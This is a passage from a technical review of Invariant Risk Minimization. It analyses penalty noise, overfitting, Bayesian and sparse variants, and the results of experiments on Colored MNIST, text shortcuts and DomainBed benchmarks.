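In the example, this gives a standard deviation of 0.045, which is nine times the true penalty and larger than the uncorrected estimate's 0.035. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.005 takes about 970 examples per environment. The product can also be negative, so a flexible model trained on a fixed split can lower its objective by giving the two halves slopes of opposite sign.

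Noise also narrows the range of useful penalty weights. Suppose that, on Colored MNIST, IRMv1 were limited to the colour predictor, the shape predictor and a predictor that always outputs zero. With 50 images per environment, the shape predictor has the lowest average objective only if $\lambda$ is between about 13 and 29. Below that range, the colour predictor has the lowest objective. Above it, the zero predictor does, because its slope, and therefore its penalty, is zero in every sample. With 1,000 images per environment, the range is about 18 to 580.

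Kamath and colleagues give a similar example with three environments. Shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time in all three, while colour disagrees 10%, 20% or 30% of the time, depending on the environment. With these exact rates, IRM with a linear classifier finds the shape predictor. When they changed the rates by at most half a percentage point, a typical sampling error with about 7,500 images per environment, IRM returned the zero predictor. IRMv1 with a moderate $\lambda$ can tolerate such errors, but Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose $\lambda$.

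In *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022) fitted a linear model that predicted an outcome from two of its causes and two of its effects. When they reduced the training data from 5,000 samples to 500, the mean squared error of IRMv1 on shifted test data rose from 2.15 to 13.75. ERM's error stayed between 27 and 30, and a model without the spurious inputs had an error of about 1. A linear model with four inputs cannot memorise 500 outcomes, so the rise in IRMv1's error is more likely due to noise in the penalty than to overfitting.

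### Memorised labels

Large networks can memorise their training data and reach zero training loss in every environment. Lin and colleagues prove that any model that does so is an optimal solution of IRMv1, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Neither the loss nor the penalty can be negative, and a smooth non-negative loss has zero slope wherever it reaches zero, so the penalty is zero too. With squared loss, for example, one example contributes a slope of $2(\Phi(x)-y)\,\Phi(x)$, which is zero when the prediction equals the label. This holds whether the network fits the labels through lung opacity, the hospital's side markers or peculiarities of individual images.

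Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, but the penalty shrinks quickly as the network fits the training labels. If a network assigns a probability of 99.3% to every recorded training label, its slope is about $-0.033$ and its penalty is 0.0011, well below the 0.0075 of the colour predictor on Colored MNIST. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) gives a general bound. If the training losses add up to at most $\delta$, the penalty in each environment is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ limits how fast the slope changes with $w$. The paper connects this result to a lack of diversity between environments, but the bound contains no measure of diversity, so a low training loss is enough to make the penalty small.

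Linear models run into this problem when they have more features than samples. *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) shows that a model using all the features then reaches an IRMv1 objective of zero, regardless of how the environments differ. If the spurious and random features alone outnumber the samples, a model with no invariant features can do the same. For example, a linear classifier trained on 300 patients would have more features than samples if it used the 512 image features that ResNet-18, a common network, passes to its last layer.

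Lin and colleagues observed the effect while training three-layer networks by ERM on 10,000 or 20,000 Colored MNIST images. They tracked, but did not apply, the penalty from REx, a related method that compares the losses of the environments. The penalty rose while the networks learned colour and fell towards zero as they memorised the labels, but 60% to 70% of test predictions still depended on colour. It vanished sooner in wider networks and with fewer images. When the networks were trained with IRMv1, REx or a third method instead, the penalties also fell to zero, and fewer predictions depended on colour, but 20% to 40% still did.

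### When a perfect fit rules out invariance

IRMv1 cannot choose between perfect fits, but perhaps a better method could. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that in some high-dimensional problems no method can. In their model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and the inputs follow

$$x\mid y\;\sim\;N\big(y\,\mu_c+y\,\theta\,\mu_s,\;\sigma^2I\big).$$

The invariant signal lies along the direction $\mu_c$, and the spurious signal lies along $\mu_s$, which is perpendicular to $\mu_c$. Environments differ only in $\theta$, which is 1 in the first training environment and $\theta_2$ in the second. A classifier's robust error is its highest error rate over all $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1.

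The theorem covers any sample sizes $N_1$ and $N_2$ above 65, with total $N$, and any margin $m$ up to $1/(4\sqrt N)$. The margin is the distance by which every training example lies on the correct side of the boundary, relative to the typical length of an input. If

$$\theta_2>-\frac{N_1m}{\sqrt{288\,N_2}},$$

then there are signal strengths, a noise level and a number of dimensions above $N$ for which each of these statements holds with probability at least 99%:

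1. A two-stage method, which does not fit the training data perfectly, has a robust error below any chosen target.
2. A simple average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, separates the training data with a margin above $1/(4\sqrt N)$.
3. Any learned classifier that separates the training data with margin $m$ has a robust error of at least 50%.

The third statement treats $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ as random directions, since otherwise a method could guess the right answer. The invariant classifier also fits the training data perfectly if the target error is small enough, but the data do not contain enough information to identify it.

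The proof first shows that a classifier gains almost nothing from directions outside the span of the training examples, so a useful classifier is essentially a weighted sum of those examples. Classifying every example from the first environment correctly requires a minimum total weight on that environment's examples, and each of them adds some of $\mu_s$ to the sum. When the spurious signal is strong enough, the accumulated spurious part outweighs the invariant part at $\theta=-1$.

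The two-stage method avoids this by imposing invariance on only two numbers, the weights that combine two classifiers. It fits one classifier per environment on half the data, then uses the other half to choose weights that give positive cases the same average score in both environments. If $\theta$ is 1 in one environment and 0.5 in the other, the two classifiers are roughly $\mu_c+\mu_s$ and $\mu_c+0.5\mu_s$. Subtracting half of the first from the second leaves $0.5\mu_c$, with no spurious part.

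This is a worst-case result, and it requires the spurious signal to be strong enough relative to the invariant one. With two environments of equal size and the largest margin the theorem allows, the condition becomes $\theta_2>-0.01$. The theorem therefore does not cover a second hospital in which the spurious relation clearly reverses, and it applies to IRMv1 only when IRMv1 separates the training data.

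In simulations by Wald and colleagues with 800 and 100 examples, IRMv1 and four other invariance methods beat ERM in low dimensions, but their advantage shrank as the dimension grew, and IRMv1 became almost identical to ERM. On Waterbirds, a penalty on the difference in false negative rates between the two backgrounds likewise worked for a single classifier with fewer than about 1,000 features, but not with more. In the two-stage method, the penalty reduced the difference by an average of 20% regardless of the number of features.

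### Bayesian and sparse versions

Lin and colleagues' remedy, Bayesian IRM, replaces the single classifier with a probability distribution over plausible classifiers. It estimates one distribution from the pooled data and one from each environment, and penalises the representation when an environment's own distribution predicts its data better than the shared one. With little data these distributions stay wide, which makes the comparison harder to overfit. They compared the method with ordinary protections against overfitting on 10,000 Colored MNIST images:

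| Method | Weight decay | Early stopping | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | None | No | 95.2% | 21.8% |
| IRMv1 | 0.001 | No | 86.4% | 35.6% |
| IRMv1 | 0.001 | Yes | 84.2% | 41.9% |
| IRMv1 | 0.01 | No | 65.3% | 49.8% |
| IRMv1 | 0.01 | Yes | 63.6% | 50.7% |
| IRMv1 | 0.1 | No | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| Bayesian IRM | 0.001 | No | 66.7% | 66.4% |

No rule based on shape and colour can exceed about 85% in training, so the first network must have memorised many of the noisy labels. Weight decay, which keeps the weights small, prevented this memorisation, but at its strongest setting the network learned nothing. Bayesian IRM had almost the same accuracy in training and testing, as a predictor based on shape should. With 50,000 images, its lead over IRMv1 was less than three percentage points.

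Sparse IRM instead limits how many of the network's weights can be active at any time during training. Zhou, Lin and colleagues reason that a small network cannot represent all the spurious and random features, so it must use the invariant ones to reduce its loss. With 50,000 Colored MNIST images, widening the hidden layers from 160 to 640 units lowered the test accuracy of IRMv1 from 68.5% to 60.2%, but raised that of Sparse IRM from 70.0% to 73.6%. A predictor that uses only shape can reach at most 75%. Sparse ERM, which has no invariance penalty, reached only 23.5% in the wider network, so sparsity alone did not help. A second network, trained to guess the colour from the first network's internal features, was right 89% of the time for IRMv1 and 50% of the time, no better than chance, for Sparse IRM.

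Further tests used ResNet-18 on two harder datasets. In one, objects appear on coloured backgrounds. In the other, each photograph is joined to a handwritten digit that serves as the spurious feature. The spurious feature matches the label 99.9% of the time in one training environment, 70% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

| Method | Objects on coloured backgrounds | Photographs with digits |
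|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.6% | 39.5% |
| IRMv1 | 72.5% | 51.3% |
| Bayesian IRM | 78.1% | 59.3% |
| Sparse IRM with the IRMv1 penalty | 87.4% | 63.9% |
| ERM on data without the spurious feature | 87.9% | 83.7% |

On the first dataset, Sparse IRM performs almost as well as a network trained without the spurious feature, but on the second it scores 20 points lower.

The theory behind Sparse IRM needed a correction. Zhou, Lin and colleagues had stated that, for a linear model, the required number of samples grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Du and Banerjee (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, found that the proof confused quantities measured in the sample with their true values. Their corrected bound for each environment is of order

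$$\text{poly}(d_{\text{inv}})\,\log\frac{E\,d}{\delta},$$

where $d_{\text{inv}}$ is the number of invariant features, $d$ the number of all features, $E$ the number of environments and $\delta$ the permitted probability of failure. The logarithm remains, but the bound also grows as a polynomial in $d_{\text{inv}}$. It is therefore most useful when a few features carry all the invariant information.

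Du and Banerjee also propose a faster method, which keeps only the largest weights in the last layer after each training step. On photographs with digits, it scored 62.4%, compared with 57.3% for their run of the original sparse method and 52.9% for IRMv1. It added 4% to ERM's training time, compared with 23% for the original. On a ten-colour version of Colored MNIST, the original did slightly better, scoring 65.2% against 63.0%.

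### What IRMv1 accepts and IRM rejects

IRMv1 can differ from IRM even without overfitting. In Kamath and colleagues' two-bit problem with 10% label noise, linear IRM with unlimited data still learns a predictor that combines shape and colour and does worse than ERM at test time. The table compares this predictor's outputs with the average label. Labels are coded as $+1$ and $-1$, and the direction that shape indicates is positive.

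| | Prediction | Average label, first environment | Average label, second environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour agree | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
| Shape and colour conflict | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 |

The predictor is too confident when shape and colour agree and too cautious when they conflict. Multiplying all its outputs by a number slightly above 1 would reduce the error when they conflict and increase it when they agree. These effects cancel exactly in each environment, so the slope is zero. The full IRM constraint allows the classifier to adjust the two outputs separately. Since the best output under conflict is 0.385 in one environment and 0.500 in the other, no single classifier is optimal in both, and IRM rejects the predictor.

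A larger $\lambda$ makes this failure worse because the solution relies more on colour. As $\lambda$ increases, the output under conflict moves from ERM's 0.446 to the mixture's 0.294. Kamath and colleagues also trained networks on the corresponding images with 100 random settings. IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, perhaps because training did not reach the exact optimum. IRMv1's disadvantage became clearer when the network processed shape and colour separately, which brought it closer to the two-bit problem.

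### Label noise and ERM

ERM also has difficulties with small samples. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) studies linear classifiers with enough irrelevant features to memorise every training label. The invariant features determine the true label, the spurious feature matches the true label at rate $c$, and random errors flip a fraction $\eta$ of the recorded labels.

A classifier based on the invariant features has to memorise only the flipped labels, a fraction $\eta$ of the data. One based on the spurious feature must memorise a fraction $(1-c)(1-\eta)+c\eta$. The difference is

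$$n(1-c)(1-2\eta)$$

examples. Gradient descent tends to find the perfect fit with the smallest weights. ERM therefore favours the spurious classifier if the invariant features need larger weights and the additional weight exceeds the cost of memorising these examples. With 300 patients and $c=0.9$, the difference is 30 patients without label noise and 15 when a quarter of the labels are wrong. Label noise thus halves the evidence against the spurious feature.

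The evidence grows in proportion to $n$, so ERM recovers with enough data. In simulations with 1,000 examples and $c=0.99$, adding label noise sharply increased errors on the minority of cases that contradict the spurious feature, and training on more data reduced them. ERM does not recover on Colored MNIST, where it relies on colour even with unlimited data.

An invariance penalty can help when labels are noisy, the spurious correlation is strong and the sample is too small for ERM to recover. Qiao and Low find that IRM and some related methods resist label noise in synthetic experiments of this kind. But when they add label noise to real-world benchmarks, they find no clear evidence that these methods outperform ERM. They suggest that ERM may rely less on spurious correlations in practice than in the synthetic data.

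### Extrapolated penalties

The 2025 method of Yoshida and Slavakis mainly addresses a lack of variety between environments. Where IRMv1 squares the average slope, they average the squared slopes of single examples:

$$J_e=\mathbb E\big[(\text{slope of one example})^2\big]=g^2+s^2 .$$

This quantity is an average, so the sample mean estimates it without bias. However, it includes the variance $s^2$ that the original penalty was meant to exclude. On Colored MNIST, it is 0.23 in both environments for the shape predictor, and 0.28 and 0.49 for the colour predictor. The method exaggerates these differences to imitate environments more extreme than those in the training data. One version, mm-IRMv1, gives extra weight to the environment with the largest $J_e$ and can give the others negative weight. The other, v-IRMv1, adds the variance of $J_e$ between environments to its sum.

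They tested both on simulated regressions with five causes, five effects and two environments of 1,000 samples each. The first environment had a noise level of 0.2. These are the errors in the coefficients of the causes, on a scale where ignoring the causes entirely gives an error of 1:

| Noise level in the second environment | IRMv1 | v-IRMv1 | mm-IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
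| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | 1.42 | 1.15 | 1.01 |

The new penalties help most when the environments differ moderately. When the environments are very similar, even the better version does no better than setting these coefficients to zero.

With ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST, v-IRMv1 raised test accuracy from 64.7% to 68.1%. The original penalty had fallen almost to zero by the end of training, while the new methods kept it higher and were more accurate. These results are averages of three runs. Yoshida and Slavakis chose the settings using data from the test environment, which a hospital preparing for unknown sites would not have. On two more natural image datasets, v-IRMv1 scored 75.9% and 58.4%, and ERM scored 76.7% and 57.7%. These differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

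The method reduces overfitting but does not rule it out. A network that fits every training label exactly has a slope of zero on every example, so $J_e$ is also zero. The new penalties also fail to correct the false mixture of Kamath and colleagues, for which $J_e$ is 0.09 and 0.11 in the two environments, compared with 0.23 in both for the shape predictor. With the amounts of extrapolation that Yoshida and Slavakis tried on images, both versions would still select the mixture over the shape predictor.

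## Controlled experiments that vary the amount of data

If memorised labels disable the IRMv1 penalty, IRM should beat ERM only once the training set is too large for the network to memorise. Ahuja and colleagues trained models with both methods on increasing amounts of data to check their bounds on sample size. On images, IRM beat ERM only above a certain sample size, but in small regression problems it did so even with the least data they tried.

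### Four versions of Colored MNIST

They divided the MNIST training images equally between two environments and built four datasets, each with a different source of correlation between colour and label. The anti-causal version is the original Colored MNIST. In the confounded version, colour depends on whether random noise flipped the label, and it gives the wrong signal 10% and 20% of the time in the two training environments and 90% of the time in the test environment. The hybrid version uses the anti-causal rule for 80% of images and the confounded rule for the rest. The covariate-shift version has no label noise and selects images so that colour matches the label 90% and 80% of the time in the training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment.

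The network had two hidden layers of 390 units. Ahuja and colleagues ran ten trials for each amount of data and chose IRM's penalty weight from four values between 10,000 and 100,000, using a held-out fifth of the training data. These are the test errors in per cent:

| Training images | Anti-causal: ERM | IRM | Confounded: ERM | IRM | Hybrid: ERM | IRM | Covariate shift: ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
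| 1,000 | 78.0 | 77.1 | 65.2 | 65.6 | 65.4 | 67.0 | 47.3 | 42.8 |
| 5,000 | 75.2 | 74.9 | 67.9 | 67.6 | 62.9 | 61.1 | 23.9 | 28.9 |
| 10,000 | 74.7 | 60.4 | 66.9 | 59.3 | 62.1 | 51.5 | 15.8 | 14.8 |
| 30,000 | 69.9 | 49.6 | 67.3 | 47.0 | 60.5 | 35.0 | 9.9 | 11.2 |
| 60,000 | 72.0 | 32.8 | 67.6 | 44.9 | 59.7 | 32.8 | 8.2 | 9.6 |

In the first three versions, where ERM has the wrong target, the two methods perform about equally well with up to 5,000 images. At 10,000 images, IRM leads by 14, 8 and 11 percentage points, with standard errors below 2 points, so its advantage appears between 5,000 and 10,000 images. Sixty times more data barely helps ERM, whose error falls by 6 points in the anti-causal and hybrid versions and rises by 2 in the confounded one.

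To be useful, IRM must beat random guessing as well as ERM. Random guessing has an error of 50%, and a perfect shape rule has an error of 25%. At 10,000 images, IRM is still worse than guessing in all three versions, and in the anti-causal version it is clearly better only at 60,000. If colour were already a yes-or-no variable, 100 images per environment would be enough for the difference between 90% and 80% to equal two standard errors. At 5,000 images, the network had 25 times as many per environment, and IRM still had no effect.

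At 60,000 images, IRM's error is 45% in the confounded version and 33% in the anti-causal version. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that correlations caused by confounders are harder to remove and may need more samples, but the two versions contain exactly the same statistical information. In the confounded version, a rule that follows shape for one colour and reverses it for the other is right 90%, 80% and 10% of the time, just as colour is in the anti-causal version. The rule's mistakes, like colour's, are also independent of the mistakes made by following shape. The only difference is that the network can read the spurious relationship directly from colour in the anti-causal version but must combine colour with shape in the confounded version. The higher error therefore reflects how networks learn such combinations, and does not show that confounding in general requires more data.

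Under covariate shift, both methods improve steadily and neither is consistently ahead, as the theory predicts.

### Ten-variable regressions

The same researchers ran four matching linear regressions, each with five causes of the outcome and five other variables. The other five were effects of the outcome in one regression, shared a hidden confounder with it in another, fit both descriptions in a third, and were unrelated to it in the fourth. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 in one training environment and 2 in the other. The table shows the squared distance between the estimated coefficients and those of the optimal invariant predictor, averaged over 25 trials.

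| Samples | Anti-causal: ERM | IRM | Confounded: ERM | IRM | Hybrid: ERM | IRM | Covariate shift: ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.57 | 0.82 | 1.48 | 0.59 | 1.81 | 1.13 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| 200 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 500 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
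| 2,000 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Here IRM's lead over ERM is largest with the fewest samples. In the confounded case, the gap has closed once there are 500 samples, and Ahuja and colleagues attribute this to ERM's very small bias in this set-up. In the anti-causal and hybrid cases, ERM's bias is larger, and IRM does better than ERM at every sample size.

IRM's lead at 50 samples is weak evidence that it had identified the spurious variables. In the confounded case, ERM's error falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$ between 50 and 500 samples, so most of its error at 50 samples is random error in the estimates. ERM was ordinary least squares, which does nothing to limit such error, whereas the IRM penalty may have reduced it by shrinking noisy coefficients. Ridge regression would be a fairer baseline because it shrinks coefficients without using the environments.

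IRM also did not reach its target with more data. Its anti-causal error stayed at 0.53 to 0.54 from 1,000 samples onwards, about 70% of ERM's error. Two environments may be too few to rule out all the spurious combinations. The penalty weights, which ranged from 0 to 0.1, may also have been too small.

### Why the images needed so much more data

Ahuja and colleagues do not test why IRM needs thousands of images but only 50 regression samples. The explanations below are inferences from their settings and from other studies.

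One likely reason is model size. The regression has ten coefficients, while the image network has over 150,000 weights between its two hidden layers alone. In the anti-causal version with 1,000 images, colour predicts the wrong label for only about 150. A network that follows colour and memorises those 150 fits every label, and the penalty then vanishes. With 60,000 images there are about 9,000 exceptions, which are harder to memorise. Two other findings support this explanation. Zhou, Lin and colleagues found that wider networks made IRMv1 less accurate. Guo, Zhang and colleagues found, in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, that IRM can deteriorate dramatically when the spurious correlation is strong, and a stronger correlation leaves fewer exceptions.

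The training schedule may also have contributed. Ahuja and colleagues trained IRM for 1,000 steps with batches of 512 images and applied the heavy penalty only after step 190. By then the network had processed about 97,000 images, which is 97 passes through a dataset of 1,000 but fewer than two through one of 60,000. On the small datasets, the network could have memorised many labels before the penalty took effect. If so, a different schedule would change the threshold.

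Other results at the same sample size also suggest that the threshold depends on the training method. With 10,000 images, IRMv1 reached 40% accuracy in the anti-causal version, while Lin and colleagues got between 22% and 51%, depending on weight decay and early stopping.

Task difficulty also matters. Zhou and colleagues used a less noisy version of Colored MNIST, on which ERM already reached 69% accuracy with 500 images, so IRM had far less to correct.

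Even with the same objective and data, different optimisation procedures can find different predictors. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) fitted IRMv1 with the usual penalty method and with an augmented Lagrangian method, which also adjusts a multiplier for the constraint during training. These are the test losses on two versions of Colored MNIST:

| Method | First version | Second version |
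|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.44 | 0.73 |
| IRMv1, penalty method | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Trained without the spurious feature | 0.58 | 0.24 |

A model that assigns a probability of 50% to every label has a loss of 0.69. The penalty method had the same training loss, so it had found the useless predictor that always outputs zero. Its better score than ERM on the first version therefore does not show that it learned to recognise shape. The augmented Lagrangian method did learn something, with a training loss of 0.62 on the first version and 0.17 on the second.

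Such problems also occur in linear models. Xiao and Madhyastha (2021), in *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation*, show that small changes to the optimal regressor can make IRMv1 unstable and sometimes worse than ERM. They also point out scaling problems. With squared loss, for example, expressing the outcome and the predictions in units ten times smaller multiplies the loss by 100 but the penalty by 10,000. A penalty weight that works in the original units is then 100 times too strong in the smaller units.

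### The gap between environments

Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, kept the amount of data at 50,000 images and varied the gap between two environments in how often colour agreed with the label. The average rate of agreement was 80%. IRMv1 beat ERM whenever the two rates differed, but it did better than chance only when the gap was about five percentage points or more. With larger gaps, its accuracy approached 70.6%, the score of the same network trained on grey images.

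The poor results at small gaps probably occurred because 500 training steps did not lead the network to the shape predictor. Sampling error does not explain them. With 25,000 images per environment, the standard error of the estimated gap is 0.36 points, so even a gap of two points would be more than five standard errors from zero. The penalty weight $\lambda$ was also large enough in principle. Choe and colleagues used 10,000, and at a gap of two points the shape predictor has a lower IRMv1 objective than a predictor that follows colour with 80% confidence once $\lambda$ exceeds about 320.

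In a second experiment, they let the label noise differ between environments, so that shape was no longer perfectly invariant. Colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. When the rates of label noise differed by 5 percentage points, IRMv1 reached 70.4% accuracy, compared with 66.2% when they were equal. When they differed by 10 points, the same difference as for colour, accuracy fell to about 50%. With larger differences, IRMv1 relied increasingly on colour and its accuracy approached ERM's. IRM thus favours the more stable feature, which need not be the one that causes the label. If hospitals differ more in how often they mislabel patients than in how they use a portable scanner, IRM could continue to rely on traces of the scanner in the images.

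Choe and colleagues also tested two cases in which shape was the better predictor even in the training data:

| | ERM | IRMv1 | Grey images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% label noise, colour right 55% and 65% of the time | 61.6% | 71.6% | 71.6% |
| No label noise, colour right 80% and 90% of the time | 92.7% | 91.0% | 97.9% |

In the first case, shape predicts the label correctly in two thirds of the pooled images where it conflicts with colour. With unlimited data, ERM would therefore rely on shape too, so its low test accuracy is due to having too little data, even with 50,000 images. Its training accuracy of 81.5% exceeds the 75% that any rule based on shape and colour can reach, so the network must have memorised some noisy labels. IRMv1 helps here by reducing overfitting, and its advantage should disappear as the dataset grows.

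The second case has the same distribution as the covariate-shift version of Ahuja and colleagues, because shape completely determines the label. With 60,000 images, Ahuja and colleagues measured accuracies of 91.9% for ERM and 90.4% for IRM. ERM was therefore slightly more accurate in both independent studies when labels were clean and data were plentiful, although IRMv1 needed 20 times as many training steps as usual in the study by Choe and colleagues.

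### Shortcuts added to text

Choe and colleagues repeated the Colored MNIST design with 67,350 training examples from film reviews. They flipped 25% of the sentiment labels and added a full stop or an exclamation mark that agreed with the label 80% or 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test. ERM reached 30.4% test accuracy and IRMv1 reached 61.4%, almost the same as a model trained on the original sentences (61.5%).

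In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, a larger test from November 2026, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues classified book reviews, news articles and film plots, using two environments and between 70,027 and 101,460 training examples. They created shortcuts through the label, a confounder and selection. For the label shortcut, they inserted a word associated with one class before words such as "the" and "of". This word agreed with the label 70% of the time in one environment, 90% in the other and never in the test data.

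IRM was 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points more accurate than ERM on the test data across all nine combinations of dataset and mechanism, but 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate on data like the training data. Grunenwald and colleagues also report that IRM still avoided shortcuts when the environments differed less and when label noise increased.

These results support the explanation based on model size. Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a linear layer on 768 features from a fixed language model, so even the smallest dataset had about 46 examples per environment for each weight of a two-class model. The experiments do not show whether IRM would still outperform ERM with a few hundred texts.

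IRM succeeded with selection but gained nothing under covariate shift on Colored MNIST. A likely reason is that a digit's shape determines its label, whereas a linear layer cannot determine from a review's text alone whether readers will find the review helpful, so the shortcut adds information that ERM uses. Selection in clinical data is probably more like the review case, because symptoms and images rarely determine a diagnosis completely.

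### More environments

Choe and colleagues also divided the 50,000 images among more environments. The rates at which colour agreed with the label always ranged from 70% to 90%.

| Environments | Images in each | IRMv1 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25,000 | 70.1% |
| 3 | 16,667 | 69.6% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 68.3% |
| 10 | 5,000 | 68.4% |

ERM's accuracy was 28.5% with two environments. Using ten environments lowered IRMv1's accuracy by less than two percentage points. This fits the theoretical result of Zhou and colleagues that the total number of samples and the diversity of the environments matter, rather than the number of environments. More environments could provide little benefit in this experiment, because colour is a single spurious dimension.

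More classes made the problem harder. With ten classes and ten colours, IRMv1's accuracy was 58.6%, compared with 39.2% for ERM and 71.9% for a model trained on grey images. Choe and colleagues suspect that the penalty works less well when it sums gradients over many outputs. In the theory of Wang and colleagues, more classes reduce the number of environments needed, but that theory does not apply to IRMv1.

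Problems with several spurious dimensions are a better test of the theorems on environment complexity. In *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021) designed three such problems, each with five invariant and five spurious features. The first is a regression of an outcome on its causes and effects. The second imitates photographs of cows and camels, with the animal's signal 100 times weaker than the background's. In the third, the invariant features separate the classes by a small margin, and the spurious features by a large margin that varies between environments.

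They used 10,000 samples per environment, so sampling error played little part. For the test, they shuffled the spurious features across examples to make them useless. These are the average errors with three environments:

| Problem | ERM | IRMv1 | Trained with shuffled spurious features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects (mean squared error) | 13.4 | 11.2 | 10.4 |
| Cows and camels (classification error) | 42% | 45% | 0% |
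| Small invariant margin (classification error) | 48% | 49% | 0% |

Aubin and colleagues then varied the number of environments from two to ten. In the small-margin problem, IRMv1 came close to the best possible error at about six environments, one more than the number of spurious dimensions. Rosenfeld and colleagues derived the same threshold for a similar model. With three environments, adding spurious dimensions increased the error.

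The other two problems do not follow this rule. In the regression, IRMv1 came close to the best possible error with fewer environments than the threshold, and additional spurious dimensions did not hurt it. In the cows and camels problem, IRMv1 remained worse than ERM even with more environments. Using the weak animal signal requires very large coefficients, which gradient descent is slow to reach. Having too few environments is sometimes the main obstacle, but meeting the threshold does not help if training cannot find the invariant predictor.

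Chen and colleagues obtained a similar result with images. They added a row of 28 noise pixels to MNIST digits, whose pattern depended on the digit in the training data but not in the test data. They trained on 12 environments of 4,500 images each. A one-layer network reached 58.6% accuracy with ERM, 59.0% with IRM and 69.1% with the feature-matching method CORAL. In a three-layer network, ERM and IRM reached about 56%, while matching the features at every layer gave 77.9%. The 54,000 training images therefore contained usable information about invariance that IRM did not extract. However, 12 environments are few for 28 spurious pixels, and the penalty weights, at most 100, were low compared with those in the Colored MNIST experiments.

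### How the choice of penalty weight affects the result

Researchers usually choose $\lambda$ using held-out data from the training environments, which favours ERM's solution. In the training environments of Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label better than shape does, so the most accurate model on held-out data is one whose penalty is too weak to remove colour, provided that the candidates include such a model. Using data from the test environment clearly favours a strong penalty, but a hospital would not have such data before deploying a model elsewhere.

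The range of candidates can matter as much as the data used to choose between them:

| Experiment | Penalty weights tried | Data used for the choice | IRM's lead over ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and colleagues, anti-causal version, 60,000 images | 10,000 to 100,000 | Training environments | 39 points |
| Choe and colleagues, film reviews | 5,000 to 50,000 | Training and test environments | 31 points |
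| Aubin and colleagues, cows and camels | Random search | Training environments | −3 points |
| Chen and colleagues, noise pixels, one layer | 0.1 to 100 | Test environments | 0.4 points |

Ahuja and colleagues did not use the test environment to choose $\lambda$, but all four of their candidates were far above the minimum of about 19 required for the shape predictor. Their selection procedure therefore could not choose ERM's solution, no matter how accurate it looked on the held-out data. Someone who did not already know that colour was spurious would have little reason to exclude smaller weights. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, access to the test environment did not help IRM. None of these studies compares the two ways of choosing $\lambda$ on the same data, so they do not show how many points each adds.

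Choe and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings on the film reviews and kept the one with the highest minimum accuracy across three test sets, one of which had the reversed correlation. Each test set had about 291 sentences, so the standard error of each accuracy was about 3 points. Choosing the best of 50 combinations therefore probably inflated its score, but chance cannot explain a lead of 31 points.

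Small datasets make it harder to choose the penalty weight. A fifth of a 1,000-image dataset is 200 images, and an accuracy of 75% measured on them has a standard error of about 3 points. The differences between neighbouring penalty weights can easily be smaller than that.

With at least three environments, one can instead hold out each in turn and test on it, but the result depends on how one combines the scores. Suppose colour agrees with the label 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, as in the three-environment experiment of Choe and colleagues. Averaged over the held-out environments, the colour rule is 80% accurate and the shape rule 75%, so choosing by average accuracy still favours colour. Choosing by worst-case accuracy favours shape, because the colour rule is only 70% accurate in its worst environment.

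## Benchmarks with naturally occurring shifts

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers chose the spurious feature and reversed its correlation with the label at test time. Other benchmarks use existing photographs, reviews or survey records from several sources, without adding a spurious feature. Researchers train models on some sources and test them on the rest. On these benchmarks, IRM has mostly matched ERM or done worse.

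### Few environments with thousands of images in each

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, which compares ERM with eight other methods on seven image collections. Colored MNIST and a set of rotated digits are synthetic, and the other five collections come from existing sources. PACS, for example, contains art, cartoons, photos and sketches, and Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs from four camera locations. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each environment in turn and trained on the others. They tried 20 random settings per method and repeated the whole study three times, which required training 45,900 networks.

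The table gives average accuracy in the test environment, first with settings chosen on held-out data from the training environments, then with settings chosen on data from the test environment.

| Collection | Training environments | Training images in each (average) | ERM | IRM | ERM, tuned on test environment | IRM, tuned on test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 3 | 2,000 | 85.7% | 84.4% | 87.1% | 84.6% |
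| VLCS | 3 | 2,100 | 77.4% | 78.1% | 77.8% | 77.1% |
| Office-Home | 3 | 3,100 | 67.5% | 66.6% | 67.1% | 67.2% |
| Terra Incognita | 3 | 5,000 | 47.2% | 47.9% | 52.7% | 50.9% |
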